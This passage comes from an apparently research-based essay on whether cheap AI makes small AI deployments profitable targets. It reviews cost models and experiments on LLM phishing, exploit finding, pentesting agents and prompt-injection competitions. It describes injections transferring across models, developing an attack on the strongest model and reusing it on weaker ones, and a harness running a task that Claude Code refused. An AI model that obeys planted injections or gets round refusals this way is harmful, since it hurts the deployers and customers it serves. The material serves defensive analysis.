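The same fall in cost changes Herley's classification example, in which a clue had to be 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others to be useful (T/d = 500). If an attempt costs a fiftieth as much and a success earns the same, the attacker needs only one success in 1,000 attacks instead of one in 20. T falls from 0.05 to 0.001, so the clue has to be only 10 times as common (T/d = 10).

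In the earlier population of a million firms with 100 viable ones, a sign that identified 50 of the 100 could wrongly include at most 950 other firms. With automation, it can wrongly include 49,950, about one firm in 20. The sign no longer has to be more accurate than a mammogram, and a visible detail such as the brand of shop software might be enough for some attacks.

A ratio of 10 is a favourable case because it assumes the agent succeeds as often as a person would. If the agent gets into only a fifth of the firms a skilled human could, the density of viable targets is a fifth as high and the ratio is 50, still a tenth of the original 500. Cheaper attempts also make some poorer firms viable, which raises the density. But attacks on those firms earn less, which lowers the average gain from a success, so T does not fall by the full factor of 50.

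### When defenders have the same tools

So far only the attacker has had AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more into a conflict, and one of their models covers the search for software flaws. Suppose a system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D of them. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

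A · (N − D) / N

as long as neither side finds more than N. Take a system with ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five the figure rises to 2.5, but at nine each it is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, when the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, and helps the defender later, when few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone.

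Better search tools have the same effect as more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated tools to favour defenders in the long run if the tools can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They call the short-run effect ambiguous because more effort may help attackers for a while, but two sides with similar tools are more likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

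The bicycle shop doesn't fit this model well, because its suppliers search for flaws and the shop then has to install their fixes. If the defender's side still fixes one flaw while the attacker goes from finding one to finding nine, the expected number of usable flaws rises from 0.9 to 8.1. Murphy and Stone likewise object that the whole debate about whether AI favours attack or defence assumes that defenders respond. They focus on what they call trailing-edge organisations, firms that depend on old software, understaff security and update late. They think it was fairly reasonable for such firms to bet that nobody would attack them, but they expect AI to make that a bad bet.

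Murphy and Stone argue that if firms wait until attacks start before investing in security, many will be looking for the same scarce specialists at the same time, and repairs can take years. An audit of Equifax, the American credit agency, found eight weaknesses in how it installed security updates. About two years later, Equifax had still not fixed them all when attackers got in through a server it had forgotten to update. But a ten-person firm that rents all its software could change much faster than Equifax, a huge company with old, complicated systems.

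*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), gives defenders more reason for hope. A thousand copies of the same attack usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI could make each attempt different, so each would be a new chance to get in. Lohn asks how many more defences would offset this.

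Suppose a target has n defences and each fails against a given attack with probability p. If they fail independently of one another, the attack gets past all of them with probability pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of N attacks does so is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L is small, N is approximately L/pⁿ, so each added defence multiplies the number of attacks the target can withstand. Lohn starts with ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time. Together they keep the chance of a breach at about one in 1,000 against five attacks. By the same formula, 25 such defences would do as well against a million attacks.

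Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Once such an attacker has got past a defence, it stays broken for that attacker, who can then work on the next one. The defender's hope is to notice one of the attempts and repair everything. The chance that at least one of Nₐ attackers gets through unnoticed is

L = 1 − (1 − uᵏ)ᴺᵃ, where k = n(1 − p)/p

Here u is the chance that a single attempt goes unnoticed, and k is the average number of failed attempts it takes to break all n defences. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The chance of a breach is below 5%. Doubling the defences would reduce it to around one in 100 million, while doubling the attackers would only roughly double it.

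This is good news for an organisation that can run 15 independent defences and has someone watching them. A small shop may have only three. If they are as good as Lohn's, the formula gives a single attacker about a 5% chance of getting through unnoticed, but with a hundred attackers the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Such a shop was safe mainly because few people tried. If nobody reads its logs, every attempt goes unnoticed, and under the formula anyone who keeps trying is certain to succeed. Lohn presents the models as simplifications, and they don't account for the possibility that a repair made after one attack also stops other attackers, which would help the shop.

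### What could still hold attackers back

The best reason to doubt that small deployments will become worthwhile targets is that attackers still have to turn stolen access into money. He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, argue in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* that an organised fraudster can't combine large scale, low cost and many separate places to receive the money. Fake accounts and scripts get cheaper in bulk, but bank cards, merchant accounts and money mules don't, because each one requires a separate identity check or recruit. Fraudsters who want to keep costs down therefore send many transactions to a few recipients, which gives them away. In one real case of promotion abuse, a warning sign was right only 16% of the time when applied to individual users, but more than 91% of the time when He and Loh looked at how often it occurred among each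 merchant's customers.

Discussions among criminals are consistent with this. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. In the part of their study that ends in January 2026, they found almost no discussion of using AI agents to automate the logistics of crime, including cashing out, though they note that established groups may do this without discussing it there.

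But He and Loh accept that their argument about this bottleneck is weaker where cryptocurrency exchanges have lax controls or thieves can resell digital goods automatically. Ransomware is another exception, though it doesn't guarantee much income. The 2017 WannaCry attack infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet Murphy and Stone report that victims paid only about $250,000.

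A shortage of ways to cash out also protects deployers with very little to steal much more than those in the middle. In the invented example, attacking everybody produces about eight successes worth $20,000 each, 75 worth $1,000 each and 750 worth $40 each. An attacker with enough mules for 80 transactions would use them on the most valuable successes and leave the $40 ones alone, but would still have broken into the systems of the 750 small deployers.

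Competition works in a similar way. Suppose that the same one deployment in 12 is vulnerable to every attacker, and that attackers share the proceeds equally. At $3 an attempt, one attacker could make a small profit from the $40 deployments, but two would both lose money. Up to 27 attackers could profit from the $1,000 deployments. Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining that their markets were saturated, especially in romance fraud and in websites built to earn advertising money. Some website operators responded to falling returns by using AI to produce even more pages. Competition reduces what each attacker earns but not necessarily what victims lose, and attackers may keep trying for some time before they learn that a market is full.

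Large campaigns, such as an agent trying 10,000 firms, also attract attention. But defenders often recognise a campaign by what its attacks have in common, and Hughes and colleagues expect generated text and behaviour to vary enough to make this harder. Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that defenders have an advantage against complicated attacks. An attack that passes through a mailbox, a store and a payment account leaves traces in all three, and a defender who connects them has a better chance of catching it. The attacker may then prefer a simpler and weaker attack. A shop owner is unlikely to connect these traces, so the argument depends on somebody doing it for the shop.

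That somebody could be the company that provides the agent. A provider can filter out a malicious instruction or fix a flaw for thousands of customers at once, and then defence scales too. Bono models a defender with N systems to protect and a fixed capacity for handling warnings. The attacker's relative advantage is proportional to

N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where γ measures how far a warning from one system helps to protect the others, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. With 100 systems and no sharing, the attacker's advantage is 100 times what it would be against a single system. If γ is only 0.1, it is about nine times, and with full sharing the number of systems makes no difference. Separate firms tend to share too little, because each bears the cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Bono proves the result only for one organisation with many systems, but a provider that hosts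 agents for thousands of shops resembles that case, since it already holds the warnings from all of them.

In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks become unprofitable once defences block more than a share 1 − c/b of them, where c is the cost of an attack and b is the gain from a successful one. For a deployment worth $1,000, the provider has to block more than 50% of attacks if each attempt costs $500, 97.5% if it costs $25, and 99.7% if it costs $3. In the invented example, defences already block 91.7% of attacks. Raising that to 93% would make attacks on the $40 deployments unprofitable even at $3 an attempt, but would do little to protect the $1,000 ones.

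Providers could also waste attackers' money by creating phantom targets, as Herley suggested, such as online bank accounts that look real but only use up an attacker's effort. Attacking a phantom used to cost perhaps $500 and would now cost $3, so a provider would have to create about 49 convincing phantoms for every real deployment to bring T/d back from 10 to 500. Software can also generate phantoms cheaply, but they work only if attackers can't tell them from real shops.

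Even a good fix from a provider can take time to arrive. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, but according to Murphy and Stone, customers whose equipment contained the library had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to test and release an update, and they never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

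A provider with many customers is also a valuable target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this as a threshold. A shared platform has stronger defences than its users, and attacking it draws more police attention, so attackers prefer it only when enough users depend on it to outweigh both drawbacks. Below that threshold, an attacker who wants money spreads attacks across less defended targets around the platform, while a state that wants to cause disruption is hardly deterred by the defences or the police attention. A shop that runs an agent on its own server would be one of these less defended targets, without the provider's filters to protect it.

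## Experiments that measure the cost of an automated attack

The $3 attempt in the last section was hypothetical. Since late 2024, researchers have published the costs of real attempts, in which language models wrote phishing emails, searched private files or looked for flaws in software. Several cost less than $3. Nearly all the experiments stopped before an attacker would have made money, so these costs cover getting a click or finding a flaw, but not turning either into cash.

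### Small programs and tailored extortion

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) start from a simple sum:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit

A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is probably easier to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have focused on popular programs. They have also relied on generic methods such as ransomware because studying each victim costs too much. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could change both habits by letting attackers look for easy flaws in thousands of little-used programs and read each victim's files to decide what to threaten.

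They tested parts of this argument on real material, mostly with models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Material | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Chrome browser extensions | 19 confirmed flaws, 3 of them serious | $270 |
| 500,000 emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company | over 600 passwords, against about 300 for an older search tool | $60–100, against $1.50 |
| The same emails, grouped by employee | one extramarital affair | several thousand dollars |
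| 680 Enron audio recordings | three conversations that incriminated the company | up to $15 |
| 1 million images from the web | 12 with real private financial details | about $10,000 |
| 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination | 708 genuine social security numbers, against 142 for older tools | not given |
| 540 photos from one researcher's phone | relatives' names, birth dates, addresses and a medical detail | not given |
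| A logged-in bank account | the steps of a $500 transfer | $3 |
| A Facebook test account | read messages and photos, sent a message | not given |
| Five web servers under the researchers' control | password theft set up on all five, though one failed to restart | not given |

The browser extensions come closest to testing whether obscurity protects anyone, since each had fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported possible flaws in 54 cases, and the researchers checked each by hand. Running the model cost $1.35 per extension, or $90 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought this too expensive, because even companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for a flaw of this general type.

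Their judgement looks right for 2025. Even if each serious flaw exposed 1,000 people, the attacker would have to make 9 cents from each just to pay for the model. By Herley's figures, criminals once paid 10 to 18 cents for a whole infected computer, and a flaw in one extension usually gives less control than an infected computer does. Somebody also had to check the 54 reports and would then have had to write the exploits, because the models could not yet write them. Carlini and colleagues say that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if a tenth of attempts fail, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. That assumes failures are easy to recognise, but in this test recognising them took expert labour. However, only one developer replied to the researchers' warnings and fixed the flaw, so an attacker who found flaws in small programs might be able to use them for a long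 time.

The cost of searching for secrets varied even more. Each incriminating Enron recording cost about $5 to find, and each private financial image cost over $800, mostly because a trading company's phone calls contain far more secrets per file than random pictures from the web. A criminal who has already broken into an office computer is searching files more like the Enron recordings. But finding one affair in the mailboxes of 150 employees cost several thousand dollars, and nobody tested whether the employee would have paid to keep it secret.

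Searching for passwords was closer to being profitable. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was worth its extra cost if a password would sell for more than 40 cents. The model also worked in languages that the older tool handled badly. When they translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. A small firm that does business in Bengali is therefore losing some of the protection it had when criminals' software handled the language badly.

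The bank transfer attack cost $3, which happens to match the cost of the invented attempt. The model needed 11 clicks and seven entries to send $500 to an address. But the researchers relayed its commands to the browser by hand, and the real bank asks customers to confirm any payment to a new recipient separately, an obstacle the model would have faced just as a human thief would.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that some of their attacks were "still too expensive to scale widely today", but they expected falling prices to change this. GPT-4o-mini, one of the cheap models they tested, cost less than a hundredth of the original GPT-4's launch price and was better at finding passwords.

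### Phishing written for one person

Klara, Herley's targeted attacker, spent an hour on each victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured how far a model could replace her. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to receive different kinds of phishing email. The link was clicked by 12% of those who got an ordinary phishing email and 54% of those who got one written by human experts. Emails from a tool that searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote the message without human help also had a 54% click rate. Having a person check and correct the tool's work raised the rate only to 56%.

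The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and each email cost about four cents. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

With about 25 people in each group, the trial could not have detected a moderate difference between the experts and the AI. The experts' email was a single invitation to join a research project, sent to all 25 people in their group, and it did as well as 25 separate messages from the AI. One well-chosen email may be enough when the victims have this much in common, but Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would work on a larger and more mixed audience.

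They also estimated profits, assuming that a successful fraud earns $136, an industry figure, and that 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% of clicks lead to one. They took those rates from sales on legitimate websites because they had no credible figures for crime. They then subtracted what the criminal could have earned in an ordinary job.

| Share of clicks that lead to money | Human expert, US wages | AI alone, US wages | Human expert, Russian wages | AI alone, Russian wages |
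|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$34 an hour | −$11 | −$5 | $18 |
| 2.35% | −$31 | $66 | −$2 | $95 |
| 7.9% | −$23 | $310 | $6 | $339 |

These profits leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money and the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. An attacker on Russian wages would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost in the middle case, and about 54,100 in the lowest. The table makes the human experts look worse than it should because it counts half an hour of work for every email, although in the trial the whole group received the same text.

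The 54% click rate was also unusually high. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. The emails came from shared templates, so the result is weak evidence about personalized messages, but it shows how much click rates depend on who receives the emails and how.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of personalised emails so far, covering 7,741 employees of a German university, from professors to technicians. The researchers started with only email addresses and found public information for about half of them. Models running on the researchers' own hardware then wrote a message for each of 3,310 people, and 10.0% clicked. A phishing researcher wrote personal emails to another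 100 people, and 24.2% clicked. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did.

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.4. That probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to people for whom the search had found no public information. Among employees with some public information, about 7% clicked on the AI's generic email and about 5% on the human-written one. These comparison groups had only about 300 people each, but their click rates suggest that personalisation raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

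Employees with little public information were not safer. In the third with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked on the personal email, against 6.3% in the third with the longest. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles vaguely, but wrote short, pointed messages when they had only a few plain facts. Only employees with no public information avoided the personal email, and they still received the generic ones.

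Each personal email cost about three cents with AI. The human writer needed seven minutes per email, or about $4 of time at the US wage that Heiding and colleagues used. A click therefore cost 30 cents with AI and almost $17 by hand, even though the human's emails were more than twice as effective. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, each paying victim costs the attacker about $13 with AI and about $710 by hand. If each paying victim brings in $136, the attack is profitable with AI but not by hand at the US wage. At Russian wages, handwritten emails would cost about $110 per paying victim and be barely profitable.

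Three cents is still about a thousand times what Carl, Herley's mass attacker, could afford to spend on personalising a drug advertisement. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email from someone's social-media posts at $0.002 to $0.004, which is still too much for Carl. Personalised emails make sense only for a fraud that earns far more per message, and even then the profit depends on how much each click earns. If personalising an email adds three percentage points to the click rate, the extra clicks bring in about 10 cents per email in the middle case above. In the lowest case they bring in less than three cents, so a criminal would do better to send the generic version.

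A criminal may also have to talk to each person who clicks. If that takes ten minutes, the cost per paying victim rises from $13 to about $52 at Russian wages, which still leaves a profit, and to about $260 at US wages, which makes the fraud unprofitable. Automating phone calls could therefore matter more than automating emails, because the labor cost of conversation can make a scheme unprofitable even when the emails are cheap.

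For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts of them. Overall, 16.5% were willing to comply, and up to 36% would or might do so when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The most convincing AI voices scored about as well as human ones. The researchers estimate that such calls lose money if the criminal pays people US wages to make them, but would be profitable with several of the AI models. People may respond to a real call differently from how they imagine they would, so the compliance rate is less reliable than the click rates from the email trials, but the difference in labour costs between human and AI callers doesn't depend on that rate.

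### Agents that look for flaws

Breaking into a network takes much longer than writing an email, and automating it brings smaller savings. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agents used ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built. A harness is the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work on a task for hours.

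One version of ARTEMIS finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, with nine valid findings in its first ten hours. It cost $59 an hour, and an American tester earns about $60. The much-quoted figure of $18 an hour is for a cheaper version, which beat five of the ten and had six valid findings. That is about $66 per valid finding for the better version and $30 for the cheaper one. The professionals averaged about seven findings each, so at $60 an hour they would have cost around $87 per finding. This comparison is only rough because the findings differed in seriousness, but the cheaper version's saving of two-thirds is modest next to the saving in phishing.

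The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 outperformed half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two of them in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents and people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it couldn't operate a graphical interface. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that every human had given up on because modern browsers wouldn't load its login page. An outdated machine may be safe from people partly because it is tedious to deal with, but tedium doesn't deter an agent.

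Flaws in smart contracts, unlike flaws in a university network, have an obvious price. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain, so a thief who finds a flaw can often take money directly, without needing a money mule or a buyer. In a research project with Anthropic in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They tested ten AI models on these contracts, only in simulation, and together the models exploited 207.

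That result doesn't show whether such attacks would be profitable, because somebody had already picked out the flawed contracts. So the researchers also ran their agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 examined each contract once, at an average cost of $1.22 and a total cost of $3,476. It found two contracts it could steal from, for a total of $3,694. That is an average of $1.30 per contract examined, and a profit of $109 per exploit.

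This was close to an ideal case for an attacker, because the contracts' code and holdings were public. The researchers had used that information to narrow 9.4 million contracts to those with at least $1,000 in trading funds. A shop's bank balance isn't public. Even so, the attack was barely profitable, because only one contract in about 1,400 was viable. In the benchmark, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money that models could take from contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Herley described this concentration of value, which leaves the typical target worth very little.

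The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could solve 73% of expert-level security problems that no model had solved before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three in ten for the previous version.

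In the blog post *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley notes that the best run by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $80, took around ten hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos costs five times as much per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. If it used as many tokens, an attempt would cost about $400. Because six in ten attempts succeeded, each complete takeover would cost about $670 on average. That is cheap for a company's entire network, but much more than an attacker would get from the bicycle shop's refund agent in a day.

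Most attempts on AISI's shorter problems cost far less. AISI reports an average of about $10 and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. It also found that each doubling of the tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which gives attackers a reason not to persist with low-value targets. For example, if an agent succeeded 10% of the time for $5 and 15% of the time for $10, the first $5 would be worth spending on any target worth more than $50. The second $5 would add only five percentage points, so it would be worth spending only on targets worth more than $100. A target worth $60 would therefore be attacked, but much less thoroughly than one worth $1,000.

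### Cost per success, and how it has moved

Dividing each cost by its success rate gives the break-even value and makes the experiments easier to compare.

| Experiment | One attempt | Cost | Success rate | What counts as success | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | an AI-written personal email | $0.05 | 54% | a click | $0.09 |
| Czybik and colleagues | an AI-written personal email | $0.03 | 10% | a click | $0.30 |
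| Czybik and colleagues | a handwritten personal email | $4 | 24% | a click | $17 |
| Lin and colleagues | ten hours of the cheaper ARTEMIS | $182 | six findings | a valid flaw | $30 |
| Carlini and colleagues | one browser extension | $1.35 | 1.5% | a serious flaw | $90 |
| AISI | one simulated network | about $400 | 60% | control of the network | about $670 |
| Xiao and colleagues | one smart contract | $1.22 | 0.07% | money, in simulation | $1,738 |

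(The five cents for Heiding and colleagues' email includes a cent for internet addresses, which spam filters soon block.)

An attack on the smart contract costs $1.22 per attempt, the least of any break-in attempt in the table, but it has the highest break-even value because it so rarely succeeds. A deployer can learn very little from a low cost per attempt without the success rate. The smart contract attack, in the last row, is also the only one that yields money directly. In the other rows, the break-even value is what a click, a flaw or a network would have to be worth to somebody for the attack to cover its cost.

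Newer models need fewer tokens per exploit and succeed more often. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. At the same price per token, an attacker could get 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. If the cost of the whole scan of 2,849 contracts fell by the same proportion, the break-even value would fall from $1,738 to about $520. It might not fall that far, because most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues measured the drop in tokens only for successful exploits. But the share of recent benchmark contracts that models could exploit also rose, from 2% to 56% within a year.

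AI-written phishing emails also improved. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the emails needed no changes in 2024, compared with 25% a year earlier. If the two versions of Mythos Preview used the same number of tokens, doubling the success rate on AISI's network would have cut the cost of a takeover from about $1,330 to $670.

The best models don't necessarily get cheaper to run, however. Mythos cost more per token than Opus 4.6, and the stronger version of ARTEMIS cost three times as much as the weaker one. But the price of a task that last year's best model could already do falls quickly. That is probably the price that matters for attacks on small deployers, since a criminal with thousands of modest targets has little use for the most expensive model if an older one can get into enough of them.

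### What the researchers didn't have to pay for

Most of these experiments started with a target already chosen. Lin and colleagues told the agents which parts of the network to examine and gave them a student's login. AISI's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has got in. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made it easy to find the right person online. A criminal who wants to attack small firms whose refund agents have no cap would have to find those firms, and none of these costs includes that search.

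The defenders were mostly absent or cooperative. AISI describes its networks as small and undefended. The university's IT staff in the ARTEMIS trial knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Czybik and colleagues had their sending server exempted from the spam filter. The filter's content checks flagged only one of 3,949 emails, but without the exemption it might have blocked more because of the sender's address. But the recipients had received a warning about phishing a week before the emails began, so a real campaign might have drawn more clicks. An undefended network may be a fair approximation of a small shop where nobody watches the logs, except that the shop's email and software providers may block some attacks.

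Refusals by AI models did little to hinder the researchers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused to do the penetration test at all, but ARTEMIS ran on the same model without a refusal. When Heiding and Lermen asked six models for phishing emails aimed at older people, Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to help, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one way of asking. A provider can also close a customer's account, and none of the experiments measured what it would cost a criminal to keep opening new ones. Czybik and colleagues ran downloadable models on a graphics processor that rents for about $2 an hour, so no provider could have refused or banned them. Their cost of three cents per email includes that rent.

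The researchers also didn't have to compete for the money. Four days after the agents found one of the two flawed smart contracts, a thief discovered the same flaw and took about $1,000. The other contract could have yielded about $2,500. A criminal who had paid $3,476 for the scan but reached the first contract after another thief had emptied it would have lost almost $1,000 overall.

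## Experiments on whether one attack works on many agents

In the experiments so far, the attacker paid for a separate attempt on almost every target. An injection could be much cheaper, because the attacker may only have to write it once. Thousands of small firms run the same few models inside the same few products, so text that fools one shop's agent may fool the next, and sending it there costs no more than an email. That would make injection a mass attack in Herley's sense, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing anyone in particular. Anthropic makes this point in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes its tests of the model.

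Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 developing an injection and emails it to all 10,000 deployments in the earlier invented example, which were worth $326 each on average. At the spam prices quoted earlier, the emails cost eight cents in total. Ignoring the work of turning successful attacks into money, the attacker breaks even if the text works on about six deployments in 10,000, or 0.06%. The attacker includes the 9,000 firms worth $40 each because leaving them out would save less than a dime. Their low value therefore doesn't protect them here, and whether the attacker profits depends on how often the same text works across deployments.

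### Public competitions

The best evidence comes from red-teaming competitions, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan runs the largest ones for AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Injections hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

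The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single attack made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over from one model to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also describes a template that an attacker could adapt to a new goal by changing a few words. It worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

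Those models are now old, but a competition with newer ones gave similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The $40,000 prize fund came to less than $5 per success, not counting the participants' time.

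Success was also harder to achieve than in the first competition, because the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give its user an answer that showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer showed no sign of it in roughly half of those. A thief who wants one quick refund may not care whether the user finds out afterwards, so the 16% figure is more relevant to that kind of attack.

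Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. About 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are somewhat inflated because the set included attacks that had already succeeded against the same model. On Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, 16% of the attacks worked.

Attacks transferred much better from stronger models to weaker ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop an attack once, against the strongest model, and reuse it on weaker ones with little extra effort. This exposes a shop with a weak model to attacks developed for other people's agents.

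Some attack texts also work on agents doing different jobs. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports a similar pattern among 1,433 winning attacks from a separate competition that Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley. A trick that got a false approval past an expense agent had the same structure as one that made a supply agent order 50 times too much.

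Even so, an attack that has worked on a model often fails when repeated on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. As many as half may have failed, so one email sent to a thousand identical agents would not compromise all of them.

The competitors had advantages that a real attacker may lack. They could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for an attack that gets one turn. But these advantages matter less when the target is a shop that uses a popular product, since an attacker can open their own account and see how it works.

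### Success rates in late 2026

Gray Swan has built a benchmark of 1,804 texts from attacks in its 2026 competitions, choosing those that transferred well between models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
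| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | – | – | 24–53% |

This is a large improvement. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, ten strong attacks had a 33.6% chance of beating Opus 4.5, then the best model available, in an earlier Gray Swan test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks.

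In the invented example, a success rate of 0.1% would give the attacker ten victims and $3,260 on average, more than the $2,000 the attack cost. A rate of 0.4% would give 40 victims and about $13,000. A model that is compromised 24% of the time within 15 attempts must be compromised at least 1.8% of the time on the first attempt, which would mean at least 180 victims. Real mailings would probably succeed less often, because the benchmark's attackers knew the scenarios.

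Attack success also varied with the type of agent. Within 15 attempts, attackers successfully attacked Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen and in none when it only called tools. The bicycle shop's refund agent only calls tools.

A rate like this also holds only for a particular set of attacks. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts at the model's release. The figure was 4.8% in the later system card, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, and Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November.

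Attackers who can keep adjusting their texts do much better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its probes, which check incoming content for hidden instructions, 13% of attempts still succeeded. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it practised on the scenarios it was tested on.

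Every successful attempt without probes came from an answer by Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's filters pass requests they flag as possible dangerous hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A deployer who pays for the newest model may therefore still share a weakness with everyone who uses the older one.

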